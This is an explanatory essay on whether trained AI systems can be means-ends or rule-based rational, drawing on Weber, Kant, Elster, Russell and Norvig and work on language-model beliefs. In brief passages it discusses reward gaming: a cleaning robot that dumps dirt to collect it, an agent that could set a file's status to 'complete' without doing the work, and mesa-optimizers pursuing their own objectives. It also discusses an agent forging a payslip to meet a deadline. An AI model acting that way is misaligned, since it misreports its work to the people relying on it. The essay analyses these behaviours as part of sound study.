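# Can machine learning systems be rational? Means-ends and rule-based rationality applied to systems trained on data

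## What are means-ends rationality and rule-based rationality, and what is a learned system?

Rationality is acting, choosing or believing as reason requires. Philosophers, economists and sociologists disagree about what reason requires, and two of their answers matter for machines. One is that a rational agent chooses suitable means to its ends. In an example from Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, someone who decides to give up smoking is rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no step towards quitting. The other answer is that a rational decision-maker applies the same general rules to every case, whoever it concerns. A tax office is rational in this way if it works out everyone's bill from one published schedule and gives no discounts to the inspector's relatives.

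Machine learning systems are programs that get their behaviour from data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Such a system might be rational in the means-ends sense but not the rule-based sense, or the reverse. Whether it is rational also depends on what one counts as the system.

A lender might use three tools to handle loan applications. The first is a written rule to refuse anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of monthly income. An applicant who earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,700 on existing debts is at 42.5%, so the lender refuses the application. If the payments were $1,500, or 37.5%, the rule would not require a refusal. The second tool is a credit scorer, a model trained on records of past loans that takes in the details of an application and returns a probability of default. The third is a language-model agent, a model that produces text and is connected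 to software tools so that its outputs become actions. When a manager tells the agent to complete all open application files by Friday, it searches the mailbox for missing payslips, writes to applicants and fills in forms.

### Weber's types of rationality

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) put rationality at the centre of his account of modern society, but he used the word in many ways and never explained it briefly. Kalberg (1980), in *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, reviewed Weber's major comparative works and found four types. Practical rationality is accepting the world as it is and calculating the best means of serving one's interests. Weber thought it typical of merchants, artisans and traders. Formal rationality is justifying decisions by rules, laws or regulations that apply universally. Officials who work this way decide "without regard to persons" and don't grant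 personal favours as the lord of a manor might. Theoretical rationality is mastering the world through abstract concepts, as theologians and scientists do. Substantive rationality is ordering action by a cluster of values, such as Calvinism, communism or the loyalties of friendship.

Kalberg stresses that, for Weber, nothing is irrational in itself, only from some standpoint, so none of these labels is praise. For example, monopolies of rank are irrational to someone who cares about market efficiency, and capitalism is irrational by the values of feudalism.

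Means-ends rationality, which philosophers usually call instrumental rationality, is close to Weber's practical type but wider. Weber tied practical rationality to selfish interests, but people can also choose means to unselfish ends, as the social theorist Jon Elster points out in his chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000). For example, a donor who compares charities and gives where the money will do most good is choosing means to an unselfish end. Means-ends rationality here is choosing what one has reason to think will achieve one's end, whatever that end may be.

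### Do general rules involve means and ends?

Scholars differ over how far apart practical and formal rationality are. Kalberg classes both as means-end calculation, based on people's interests in the practical type and on rules in the formal type. On his reading, a bureaucracy aims to resolve problems as precisely and efficiently as possible by ordering them under general regulations. Elster, by contrast, argues that Weber's formal rationality in law and bureaucracy consists mainly of bringing individual decisions under general rules, not of reasoning from ends to means. In the economy, Weber saw capital accounting as the highest form of formal rationality. Elster extends his argument to the economy too, on the ground that formally rational business needs formally rational courts and administration.

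Elster grants that a formally rational order may serve somebody's ends, and Weber thought it served those who held economic power. But a person who decides a case under the rules need not be reasoning about those ends. Elster points out that it can be efficient to settle a matter by tossing a coin, but efficiency doesn't determine how the coin lands. The lender's written rule works the same way. Its directors may have picked 40% because defaults climb steeply above that level, but the clerk who applies the rule divides one number by another, compares the result with 40%, and need not think about defaults.

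Kalberg's description suits a firm or a laboratory, where people calculate within rules. Elster's seems more accurate for legal and administrative decisions, and some of Kalberg's own material supports it, since both men cite Weber's remark that formal law considers only the unambiguous general characteristics of a case, which leaves a judge little room to calculate means. Rule-based rationality, then, is deciding each case under general rules that apply alike to all cases, and Weber's formal rationality is its institutional form.

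The disagreement matters for machines because, if formal rationality always included means-end calculation, a device that pursued no end could not have either kind of rationality. On Elster's reading, either kind can occur without the other. An experienced loan officer who relies on sound hunches may choose good means to the lender's profit without applying a rule to any case. A lender that refused every applicant whose surname began with Q would be treating cases alike under a general rule, but the rule would not serve any end.

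Elster also insists that formal rationality belongs to institutions. A legal system or bureaucracy is formally rational because it is calculable and predictable, and the individual clerk contributes by doing what the institution requires, whether from duty or from fear for his career. How Weber's criteria apply when an algorithm takes over part of the clerk's work is a separate question, since a learned model may contain no rule that anyone wrote down.

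The meaning of "rule" has changed over time, according to a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. From the early Middle Ages to the mid-nineteenth century, the word chiefly meant a model or code of conduct, such as the Rule of Saint Benedict for monks. The sense of an algorithm, a procedure like those of arithmetic, began to rise in the early nineteenth century, along with calculating machines and national civil services. By the early 1950s, the hope of reducing reason itself to algorithmic rules had spread through psychology, economics and political theory, and judgment was no longer considered an essential part of reason. Applying a monastic rule presumably took judgment, whereas applying the lender's 40% rule takes only arithmetic.

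### Kant's two kinds of imperative

Kant drew a similar contrast long before Weber. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he divided the commands of reason into hypothetical and categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as necessary for something else that one wills, or might will, whether or not that end is good. Kant wrote that the instructions a physician needs to cure a patient and those a poisoner needs to kill one are of equal worth in this respect, since each set serves its aim perfectly. The underlying principle is that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason governs his actions. Kant thought this principle needed little defence. Recent philosophers have turned it into a requirement of means-end coherence among a person's intentions and beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's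 *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) surveys their work.

A categorical imperative commands an action without reference to any further end. Kant's formula is to act only on a maxim (the principle on which a person acts) that could also serve as a universal law. This resembles rule-based rationality only in that it makes no exceptions based on who someone is. Kant's moral law comes from reason alone and binds every rational being, while the 40% rule comes from a board of directors and binds one company's applicants. A lender can exemplify Weber's formal rationality without doing anything Kant would count as acting from duty.

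Kant wrote that everything in nature works in accordance with laws, but only a rational being can act in accordance with its *representation* of laws. A stone falls as the law of gravity describes, with no grasp of the law. Kant also thought that someone who conforms to the moral law from some other motive does so only by accident, and that the same motive will often lead them to break it. Similarly, a credit scorer whose outputs have matched the 40% rule on every application so far may not be acting on a representation of the rule, and may break it on a later application.

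### The rational agent of the AI textbook

Artificial intelligence took up the means-ends sense and gave it a form that engineers could build to. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. An ideal rational agent does whatever it can expect to do best by a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and the knowledge its makers built in. In symbols, it picks the action *a* for which

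E[ M | p, k, a ]

is greatest, where M is the score on the performance measure, *p* the sequence of everything perceived to date, *k* the built-in knowledge, and E the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The approach is still in use: Drake University's *Intelligent Agents and Environments*, a set of course slides that follows the chapter, identifies AI with the pursuit of rational action.

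Russell and Norvig have outside observers set the performance measure, partly because some agents could not report how satisfied they were and others, especially people, would deceive themselves. The agent also does not need to represent its goal. A pocket calculator that displays square roots counts as a simple agent, and it can do its job perfectly without representing the aim of being accurate. They write, with some humour, that a clock that stays on California time after its owner flies to Australia is acting rationally, because it cannot perceive the move.

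Kant's agent wills an end, but the textbook definition leaves open what an agent is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything. Russell and Norvig give an example as a warning to designers. If a cleaning robot's performance is measured by the amount of dirt it picks up, a clever robot will carry in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. By the textbook definition, that robot may be perfectly rational relative to the measure, though the designer wanted a clean floor. For means-ends rationality, an end is what the agent itself is trying to bring about, which can differ from what the designer wanted and from what was rewarded in training.

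### Success and good reasons

Suppose the lender's agent does finish every file by Friday. This success does not show that the agent is rational, because an action can coincide with the rational course and still be irrational. Elster makes this point against Weber, who recommended that sociologists first work out what a rational person would have done, in a stock-market panic for example, and then attribute departures from that course to irrational forces. A mathematician who reaches a true conclusion by false reasoning has not been rational, and presumably Weber would have agreed. In Elster's view, Weber confused rationality as success with rationality as acting for good reasons.

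Two of Elster's other cases strengthen the objection. In one, which he takes from the economist Kip Viscusi, smokers and non-smokers both process information in a way that exaggerates the dangers of smoking, but smokers also have a self-serving bias that plays the dangers down. The two errors partly cancel, so smokers end up with more accurate beliefs than non-smokers, but they are no more rational. In the other, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip slips. His desire and belief fit the outcome and caused it, but he never chose to let go.

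For an action to be rational on the account Elster takes to be standard in economics and decision theory, it has to meet three conditions:

- It is the best means of satisfying the agent's desires, given the agent's beliefs.
- The beliefs are well grounded in the information the agent has. Somebody who sticks a pin in a doll in order to kill an enemy meets the condition on means and fails this one.
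- The agent has gathered a sensible amount of information. A driver in a hurry in a strange city should perhaps buy a map, while a doctor who orders too many tests may lose the patient.

The desires and beliefs must also cause the action in the right way, a condition the climber does not meet. Desires may influence how much information a person collects, but they must not shape the beliefs directly, because that would be wishful thinking.

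Meeting these conditions does not guarantee success, and Russell and Norvig agree with Elster on this point. In Russell and Norvig's example, a man crosses an empty street to greet a friend, and a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner crushes him. Crossing was rational, because rationality concerns expected success given what one has perceived. Being able to detect the falling door would have improved his chances without making him more rational.

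Unlike Elster, Russell and Norvig judge an agent by which action follows which sequence of perceptions, regardless of what produces the action. A lookup table listing the right action for every possible sequence would pass their test. They reject such a table on practical grounds, because for chess alone it would need about 35^100 entries, it would take far too long to build, and it would fail if the environment changed unexpectedly. On Elster's account, the more basic problem is that no desires or beliefs produce the table's moves. So the agent that finished the files by Friday could meet the textbook standard based on its outputs and the information available to it, but Elster's standard also requires facts about what produced those outputs.

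### How training turns data into a model

Machine learning makes the question of causes hard because nobody writes the steps a learned model takes to reach an output. Developers choose a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training procedure uses data to set them.

A toy version of the credit scorer has two parameters, *b* and *w*. From an applicant's ratio of debt payments to income, *x*, it computes a probability of default:

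p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wx))

Both parameters start at zero, so *p* is 0.5 for everybody. The first training record is for a borrower with a ratio of 0.425 who defaulted. A common measure of the model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which here is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The training procedure calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, then takes a step in that direction. With a step size of 1, *b* goes to 0.5 and *w* to about 0.21. For the same borrower, *p* is now 0.64 and the error is 0.44. The procedure then moves on to the next record. After many thousands of steps, the parameters settle at values that fit the records about as well as this formula can. The training objective is the quantity that the procedure lowers or, in other cases, raises.

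Current systems work on the same principle at a much larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes deep learning, in which data pass through many layers of connected units and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. In an image model, the early layers might come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces. Training produces these features without programmers specifying them. Developers of a language model begin with pre-training, which takes weeks or months and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. For text, the model is usually trained to raise the probability it assigns to the word that actually came next, given the words before it.

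Prediction training supplies a correct answer for every example, while reinforcement learning supplies only a score. The model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and the procedure makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, which suits mathematics and computer code. To train the lender's agent this way, developers might let it work through thousands of simulated files and give it a reward of 1 for each file it completes.

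This difference matters for means-ends rationality. Training compared the scorer's outputs with a record of what borrowers had already done, so no output affected whether a loan was repaid. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs for their effects, so the agent's habits of action would survive training because they led to completed files. That makes the agent the more natural candidate for something that chooses means. It doesn't establish that completing files is the agent's end, or that the agent has an end at all, because training that selects behaviour for its effects can produce a habit that tends to have those effects without producing an aim.

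After training stops, the parameters stay fixed. The scorer is then a single function that turns any application into a number, so two applications with identical entries get identical scores. A language model's parameters are also fixed in use, but its output may vary because most such systems choose each word partly at random. Some models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, which takes more computation but doesn't change the parameters. Developers often train a model further after release, which produces a new function.

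### Three candidates for rationality

People who ask whether "the system" is rational may have any of three things in mind.

The *training procedure* is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. It does not refuse loans or complete files, and it has usually finished before the first applicant arrives. It can still look rational in both senses, because it lowers error or raises reward, often very effectively, and applies the same update formula to every borrower's record.

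The *trained model* is the function that the procedure returns, with its parameters fixed. The scorer and the language model inside the agent are trained models. If a model's outputs fit some goal well, that may be due more to the process that produced the model than to anything the model does. Russell and Norvig give the example of a dung beetle, which digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. Evolution shaped this routine, which normally serves a purpose, and the beetle follows it even when it can no longer serve that purpose.

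The *institution* is the organisation that uses the model, in this case the lender. It chose to buy a scorer, decided to refuse loans when the predicted default probability is above some cut-off, and wrote the instruction about Friday. It has ends, including profit, and Weber's formal rationality applies to institutions of this kind. It could have sound means-ends reasons for relying on a scorer that has no ends, just as people can have sound reasons for drawing lots.

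The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the larger product built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. An agent is likewise a model plus "scaffolding", the tools and code that let it plan, remember and act. Different companies may handle different stages of development, so the lender's agent may well run on a model that another firm trained, inside software that a third firm wrote. If that agent sends an applicant's payslip to the wrong address, the fault could lie in the model, the scaffolding or the manager's instruction, and showing that one of them is rational or irrational would not show whether the others are.

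## What must a trained model have before it can count as rational or irrational?

A toaster that burns the bread is faulty, but nobody would call it irrational. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses the toaster to distinguish two ways of failing to be rational. Something is arational if the norms of rationality do not apply to it, and irrational if they apply and it falls short of them, like a person with contradictory beliefs. So before anyone can justifiably call the lender's agent irrational for mishandling a file, they have to show that it has whatever the norms of rationality apply to. For means and ends, the norm philosophers discuss most is means-end coherence, which applies to intentions and beliefs.

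### Means-end coherence

Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, gives the usual formulation: rationality requires that, if one intends to X and believes that one will X only if one intends to Y, then one intends to Y. In his example, someone intends to swim in a race tomorrow and believes that she must intend to register online, but does not intend to register. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a time, *t*. A person is means-end incoherent at *t* if, at that moment,

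- she intends to E,
- she believes that she will E only if she intends, at *t*, to M, and
- she does not intend to M.

Suppose it is Friday afternoon and one application still lacks a payslip, which only the applicant can supply. The agent is incoherent if it intends to complete the file today, believes it will do so only if it now intends to email the applicant, and does not intend to email.

Most everyday failures do not meet this definition. An agent that thinks it could phone instead can coherently not intend to email. To be incoherent, the agent must also believe that *intending* the means is necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may be sure that she will cause pain, but she need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends to cause pain. She does have to intend to use her instruments. On Monday the agent could have left the email for later,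 and Brunero allows people a reasonable delay in bringing their attitudes into line. In his swimming case, he rules out that excuse by supposing that others have pointed out the conflict and that registration is about to close. An agent that forgets the email because the request has dropped out of the text it can process has presumably lost the belief, so it is forgetful, not incoherent.

Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, class means-end coherence as a structural norm, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, and contrast it with substantive rationality, which is responding well to reasons. To judge whether it makes sense for someone to intend to go to medical school, one needs to know her chances, the costs and what she would enjoy. But if she intends to go, believes she must take the entrance exam and does not intend to take it, one can see that she is incoherent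 without knowing any of that. A campaigner who thinks the lender's loans are ruinous and the manager who wants them approved could therefore agree that the agent is incoherent.

The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum bases his theory of instrumental rationality on intentional actions instead of intentions. This has some appeal for software because an agent's actions appear in a log. Brunero replies that a person who has decided to swim but has not yet acted can already be irrational. In any case, Tenenbaum's theory wouldn't make the question about machines much easier, because an action is intentional in his sense only if the agent is pursuing an end.

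### Three ways out, and the scope of the requirement

The agent could escape the conflict by forming the intention to email the applicant, by giving up on finishing today, or by ceasing to believe that the email is necessary. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality is indifferent between these. Write I for "intends", B for "believes" and R for "rationality requires". On the narrow-scope reading, the requirement is

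if I(E) and B(E only if I(M)), then R( I(M) )

and on the wide-scope reading it is

R( if I(E) and B(E only if I(M)), then I(M) ).

Where R is placed makes a practical difference. Suppose the agent believes that it will finish on time only if it intends to forge the payslip. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires it to intend the forgery, whereas the wide-scope reading requires only that it not hold this belief and intend to finish on time without also intending the forgery, so it can comply by abandoning the deadline. The standard example is a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he must intend to kill his rival to do so. If people ought to do what rationality requires, the narrow-scope reading implies that the ruler ought to intend the murder simply because he intends to stay in power. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", and most regard it as unacceptable.

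Critics object that the wide-scope reading treats every way of resolving the incoherence as equally rational, when giving up the belief about means seems less rational than giving up the end or intending the means (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Problems for Wide-Scoping*). An agent that stopped believing the email was necessary merely because it didn't intend to send one would be doing something like wishful thinking. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report a reply that seems right: a separate rule can forbid basing a belief on the absence of an intention, so the coherence requirement doesn't have to. The wide-scope reading is therefore better for judging the lender's agent, because it counts the incoherence as irrational without implying that the agent should commit forgery.

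The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz doubted that instrumental rationality is a distinct norm. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) argued that the failings that stop people taking means also stop them adopting ends. His example is a teacher who believes he ought to care how well he teaches. If he does not care, he shows weakness in adopting an end. If he does care, and believes that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but doesn't write them, he shows weakness again. The second lapse may be called "instrumental irrationality", but it is the same kind of failing as the first. According to Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, Raz still accepted that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to do what would help attain it.

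Raz also argued directly against the wide-scope requirement. He held that people have reason to do whatever would bring them into conformity with the reasons they have. If the agent had a reason to be coherent, it would therefore have a reason to forge the payslip, since forging it would make the agent coherent. The philosopher John Broome objected that Raz's principle is too broad, because it gives a hungry person a reason to do anything that would end the hunger, even something fatal. One can also accept that the agent has a reason to forge the payslip but hold that other reasons vastly outweigh it.

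Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, reports that Raz's objections turned out to be instances of broader worries about all coherence norms, so few philosophers now see a special problem about means and ends. Sylvan does, partly because much of what passes for means-end reasoning is something else. When someone knocks before entering your room, the knock is itself the act of respecting your privacy on that occasion, not a means to it. Likewise, checking that a payslip belongs to the right applicant may be part of completing a file rather than a means to completing it.

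Raz himself held that incoherence shows that an agent's rational capacities are functioning badly. Malfunction alone therefore doesn't make a machine irrational. A thermostat with a stuck switch is functioning badly but is still arational. Whether or not Raz is right about the norm, someone who calls the lender's agent irrational has to credit it with something like intentions and beliefs.

### What it takes to have an end

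The least demanding account keeps the AI textbook's performance measure and judges a system only by its success. Guan's undergraduate thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, sets out a version that requires only a score above some threshold. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C passes, as does the agent when it completes the files. A credit scorer with a low error rate also passes, if producing a credit score counts as acting. Guan objects, much as Elster does, that success can come from luck or blind routine. The account also cannot distinguish incoherence from other kinds of failure. A broken thermostat and a person who fails to do what she knows her plan requires would both get low scores, though only the person is irrational.

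Other philosophers start from prediction. In what Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance", one treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On his view, a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires. He was willing to attribute a few very simple ones to a thermostat, although anyone who understands the switch can predict its behaviour just as well without them. The credit scorer is similar, because its formula predicts its outputs exactly and assuming that it wants to be accurate adds nothing. The agent is a much better candidate. A manager who assumes that it wants to finish the files and that it believes a payslip is missing can predict that it will search the mailbox, which nobody could work out by reading billions of parameters.

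Donald Davidson, who devised the case of the climber, thought that an interpreter can credit someone with a belief only as part of a large and mostly coherent pattern of attitudes. He also restricted belief to creatures with language, which excludes the thermostat and the scorer. The agent produces language, but Davidson would have asked whether it was communicating with anyone.

If the agent never sends the email, an observer can say that it intended to finish and was incoherent, or can revise the interpretation and say that it never intended to finish. An observer who always revised would never find anything irrational. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss Worsnip's proposal that an agent counts as having an intention only if it has some disposition to resolve such a conflict when the conflict is in full view. This suggests a way to choose between the two interpretations. The observer could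 tell the agent, "You have said this file will be done today, it needs the applicant's payslip, and you haven't asked for it." If the agent then sends the email, or reports that it will miss the deadline, that is some evidence that it had the intention and had neglected it. If it keeps promising to finish and does nothing, it probably had no such intention.

A third approach looks for ends inside the system. It rests on functionalism, which Sekatskaya (2026) sets out in *Against Coercion* as the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, whether a brain or a computer realises it. An end would then be an internal state that represents an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. Patrick Butlin, who has applied this sort of thinking to reinforcement learning, argues that it can produce agents where training on labelled examples does not, because it rewards outputs for their effects.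 Many reinforcement learning systems store estimates of how valuable a situation or action is likely to be, and some also use a model of their environment to compare possible futures before they act. Systems that compare futures in this way have a stronger claim to be acting for reasons.

On this account, the thermostat is a borderline case. Its dial setting stands for a temperature and controls the heating, but the device has no representation of alternative ways to reach that temperature. The credit scorer represents the risk of default but no outcome that it is meant to bring about. The agent may have more than either. If it writes "ask applicant for payslip" in its notes, and deleting the line would stop it from sending the email, the note has part of the causal role of an intention. Sekatskaya also cites Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found a shared internal workspace in Anthropic's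 Claude models and could decode concepts from it that affected the text the models then wrote. This is evidence that something inside a language model guides what it does, but it does not establish that any of the decoded states is an intention, since a concept can influence a sentence without setting a goal.

Weber would presumably also have required consciousness. Kalberg finds that all four of Weber's types of rationality involve mental processes that consciously strive to master reality. Almost everyone would agree that thermostats and credit scorers have no such processes. Whether the lender's agent has them depends on whether language models are conscious, and Sekatskaya notes that philosophers and neuroscientists do not agree on that. But Weber was classifying the actions of people, who are conscious anyway, so his description is weak evidence that rationality requires consciousness.

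In her 1997 paper on the normativity of instrumental reason, Christine Korsgaard says that to will an end is to commit oneself to taking the means, not just to want something and be caused to pursue it. A person can fail to live up to a commitment, and Korsgaard argues that a genuine requirement must be one that its subject could violate. A working thermostat cannot neglect its means, because if it doesn't turn the heating on when the room gets cold, it is broken. A scorer likewise returns whatever its parameters determine. But the agent could leave the email unsent while every part of the software works as built, so it could at least fail to pursue its end. It is harder to establish that the agent holds itself to that end. It might write, "I should have emailed on Wednesday," but a model trained on enough apologetic emails could produce that sentence without being committed to anything.

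Of these accounts, the one based on internal representations is the most useful for trained models. Investigators can look for such representations without first explaining consciousness, and the account can distinguish an agent that has no end from one that has an end and neglects it. The other accounts still provide useful checks. If a supposed representation of a goal did not help predict behaviour, or never led the agent to repair a conflict when someone pointed it out, there would be reason to doubt that it was an intention.

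### Whose ends are they?

A common objection is that any ends a machine appears to have really belong to someone else. The householder sets the thermostat, the lender's developers chose what to reward, and the manager decided on Friday. It is easy to confuse a machine's ends with those of the people behind it. Guan, for example, defines an instrumentally rational agent as one whose acts are good for "its ends", but also describes an instrumentally rational machine as one that performs well for "our ends". These are different, because a hammer can be good for our ends without having any of its own.

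The reply is that an end's origin does not settle whose end it is. A saleswoman gets her monthly target from her employer, and her ambition may come from her parents, but if she intends to meet the target and does not intend to call any customers, the incoherence is hers. The target is her end because of the part it plays in her thinking and conduct. Likewise, if a state inside the lender's agent represented completed files and guided its choices in the right way, its origin in a manager's message would be no reason to deny that the end was the agent's.

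One might object that the agent would drop the Friday deadline as soon as the manager told it to. But so would a conscientious employee, and we would say that her more lasting end was to do her job. This reply removes one reason for denying that a machine has ends, but it gives no reason for thinking that it has any. A letter has its destination written on the envelope, but it isn't trying to get there. Someone who thinks the agent is like the letter, because nothing matters to it, is objecting that it has no ends at all, rather than that its ends aren't its own.

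### Why the training objective may not become the model's end

We also shouldn't infer a model's end from its training objective. Training lowered the credit scorer's prediction error, for example, but when the lender uses the finished scorer, nothing in it calculates that error or tries to lower it.

The gap is more worrying for the lender's agent, because it may have an end, and that end may be the wrong one. Suppose the developers gave the agent a reward of 1 whenever a simulated file reached the status "complete", and in the simulation this could happen only if all the file's documents were present. This training could produce at least three different agents. One has habits, such as searching mailboxes and sending reminders, but no end. Another has the end of getting the paperwork in order. A third has the end of making the status field read "complete".

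If all three would take the same actions in every simulated file, they would earn the same average reward, so the training objective does not favour any of them. Which one emerges depends on other things, such as the network's initial parameters and which patterns it learns most easily. The difference might show only when the lender gives the agent software that lets it edit the status field directly. An agent whose end is orderly paperwork would still write to the applicant, while one whose end is changing the field could just change it.

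Sekatskaya explains a mesa-optimizer as a subsystem that emerges during training and searches for ways to achieve its own objective, which may differ from the one the designers specified. The term covers only systems that search, so an agent that runs on habits is not a mesa-optimizer, even if its habits produce results the designers did not want.

The same distinction undermines the argument that a language model cannot think because it only predicts the next word. Sekatskaya replies that this confuses the training objective with the mechanism that achieves it. If the best way to predict text involved building a model of the world, training for prediction could produce such a model. The reply does not show that training did produce one, or that the resulting system has ends. Those are empirical questions, and experiments on how trained models pursue goals can help answer them.

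### Do language models have beliefs?

Means-end coherence requires beliefs as well as intentions, and Hofweber and colleagues offer the most detailed argument about whether language models have beliefs. They use "rational" in a "representational" sense, which, like Elster's standard, requires behaviour to arise in the right way from internal states such as beliefs. They set aside a "deflationary" sense close to the AI textbook's. They grant for the sake of argument that some states inside language models represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs.

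The fact that people can learn from a model that Paris is the capital of France does not show that the model knows or believes it. People can also learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything. Even a system that represents something need not believe it. You can imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake, but if you believe it when it is false, your belief is defective, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen. Hofweber and colleagues hold that belief differs from other representations because truth is its standard of correctness.

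They then separate models by training. A *pre-trained* model, in their sense, has learned only to predict the next token, roughly the next word. Its internal states function correctly if they help with that prediction. A false but simple picture of the world might help more than an accurate one, in which case its falsity would not be a defect. So none of the model's states are beliefs, even if it contains a detailed world model. *Fine-tuning* can change this. When people rate a model's answers and reward truthful ones, further training can select internal states for their contribution to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of those states' standard of correctness. A camera feed might have a similar effect. Training on true text might too, but only if the developers chose the text because it was true.

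Whether coherence norms apply depends on the same division. Internet text contains contradictions, so a model trained only to capture it has no reason to be consistent. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, so contradictory beliefs about it cannot all be true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model that aims at truth is subject to the same norm of consistency as people. On their view, pre-trained models are generally arational, while models fine-tuned for truthfulness can be rational or irrational.

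#### From next-token probabilities to credence

Coherence norms also govern credences, and it isn't obvious what a language model's credences are. Its probabilities concern which token comes next in a text and not whether a proposition is true. Hofweber and colleagues bridge the gap with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The idea is to ask the model, "Is it the case that *p*?" and see how probable an affirmative answer is. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting ("yes", "yeah", "indeed" and so on) to get as(*p*), and the probabilities of all the ways of dissenting to get ds(*p*). Since a model may also dodge the question, they leave evasions out and define credence as

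cr(p) = as(p) / ( as(p) + ds(p) ).

Suppose someone asks the lender's language model whether an application lacks a payslip. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 and other forms of assent 0.10, and it gives "no" 0.18 and other forms of dissent 0.02. The remaining 0.20 goes to replies such as "I can't discuss individual applications." Total assent, as(*p*), is 0.60 and total dissent, ds(*p*), is 0.20, so the model's credence is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. Counting only "yes" and "no" gives 0.50/0.68, or about 0.74. Hofweber and colleagues think this shortcut may be good enough in practice.

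They exclude answers like "I'm quite sure that it does", because these combine assent with a comment on the model's own confidence. What a model says about its confidence should match its credence, but we couldn't test this if those statements had been used to calculate the credence. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the model is coherent, so cr(*p*) and cr(not-*p*) may not add up to 1.

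Hofweber and colleagues borrow an argument from the philosopher James Joyce to show that a model's credences in a claim and its negation ought to add up to 1. Suppose the model's credence that the payslip is missing is 0.75 and its credence that the payslip is *not* missing is 0.45. The Brier score measures inaccuracy as the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. If the payslip is missing, the score is 0.25² + 0.45², or 0.265. If it isn't, the score is 0.75² + 0.55², or 0.865. Lowering both credences by 0.10, to 0.65 and 0.35, makes them sum to 1 and reduces the scores to 0.245 and 0.845. The coherent pair is therefore more accurate whether or not the payslip is missing. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there is a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case. So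 anything that aims at accuracy, whether a person or a fine-tuned model, has a reason to have coherent credences.

#### How good is the argument?

The weakest part of the argument is the link between training and truth. Human raters reward answers that they believe to be true, so they reward a falsehood they all believe as much as a fact. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that similar doubts arise about perception, which may connect people only to how things appear. Their verdict on pre-trained models also has a problem. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors reproduce, and false beliefs can help with that. Yet Hofweber and colleagues hold that a person's false belief is defective even when it is useful. If human beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, although natural selection did not select for truth as such, it is unclear why a pre-trained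 model's world model could not be judged the same way. Hofweber and colleagues need to identify some further difference between the two cases, beyond the fact that the model was trained to predict.

The Minimal Assent Connection is useful as a measurement, but it cannot show that a model has beliefs. The formula yields a number for pre-trained models as well as fine-tuned ones, and Hofweber and colleagues say only that it gives the strength of a belief if there is a belief to measure. They also restrict it to "revealed" belief, so it would fail for a model that could lie. Training a model to be agreeable might make "yes" more probable without strengthening any belief. Means-end coherence also depends on beliefs that guide action. If the lender's agent answers "yes" when asked whether the payslip is missing, then submits the file as though the payslip were there, its answer is poor evidence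 of the belief it acts on.

Hofweber and colleagues think that norms for revising beliefs over time do not yet apply to language models, because nothing counts as evidence for these models. When engineers edit or retrain a model, they change it from outside, and the model does not respond to a reason. This seems right about retraining but less convincing for an agent that receives mail. When an applicant's payslip arrives, the agent reads it and acts differently, although its parameters stay the same, and this at least resembles learning from the payslip.

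They also see a conflict that makes irrationality hard to diagnose. A fine-tuned model that contradicts itself may be violating the norm of coherence, or it may be accurately capturing contradictory text. They propose to separate these possibilities by training models from scratch on data with a known amount of inconsistency. But the conflict seems to bear more on why a model is incoherent than on whether it is. Someone who believes two incompatible doctrines is incoherent even if he has the good excuse that his parents taught him both.

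Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only half of what the lender's agent would need, because Hofweber and colleagues leave intentions for later work. Asking the model "Do you intend to email the applicant?" would not fill the gap. A yes would at best show what the model believes about its intentions, and people are sometimes wrong about their own.

### Another use of "arational"

Füchslin and Flumini (2022), in *AI as Arational Intelligence?*, use the same word for a different contrast. For them, "rational or irrational" concerns how well an agent performs, and "rational or arational" concerns whether anyone can explain how it does so. A person who rides a bicycle well usually cannot give a complete account of how she does it, though she may be able to teach a child to ride. Calling her ability arational in their sense does not imply any fault in her riding.

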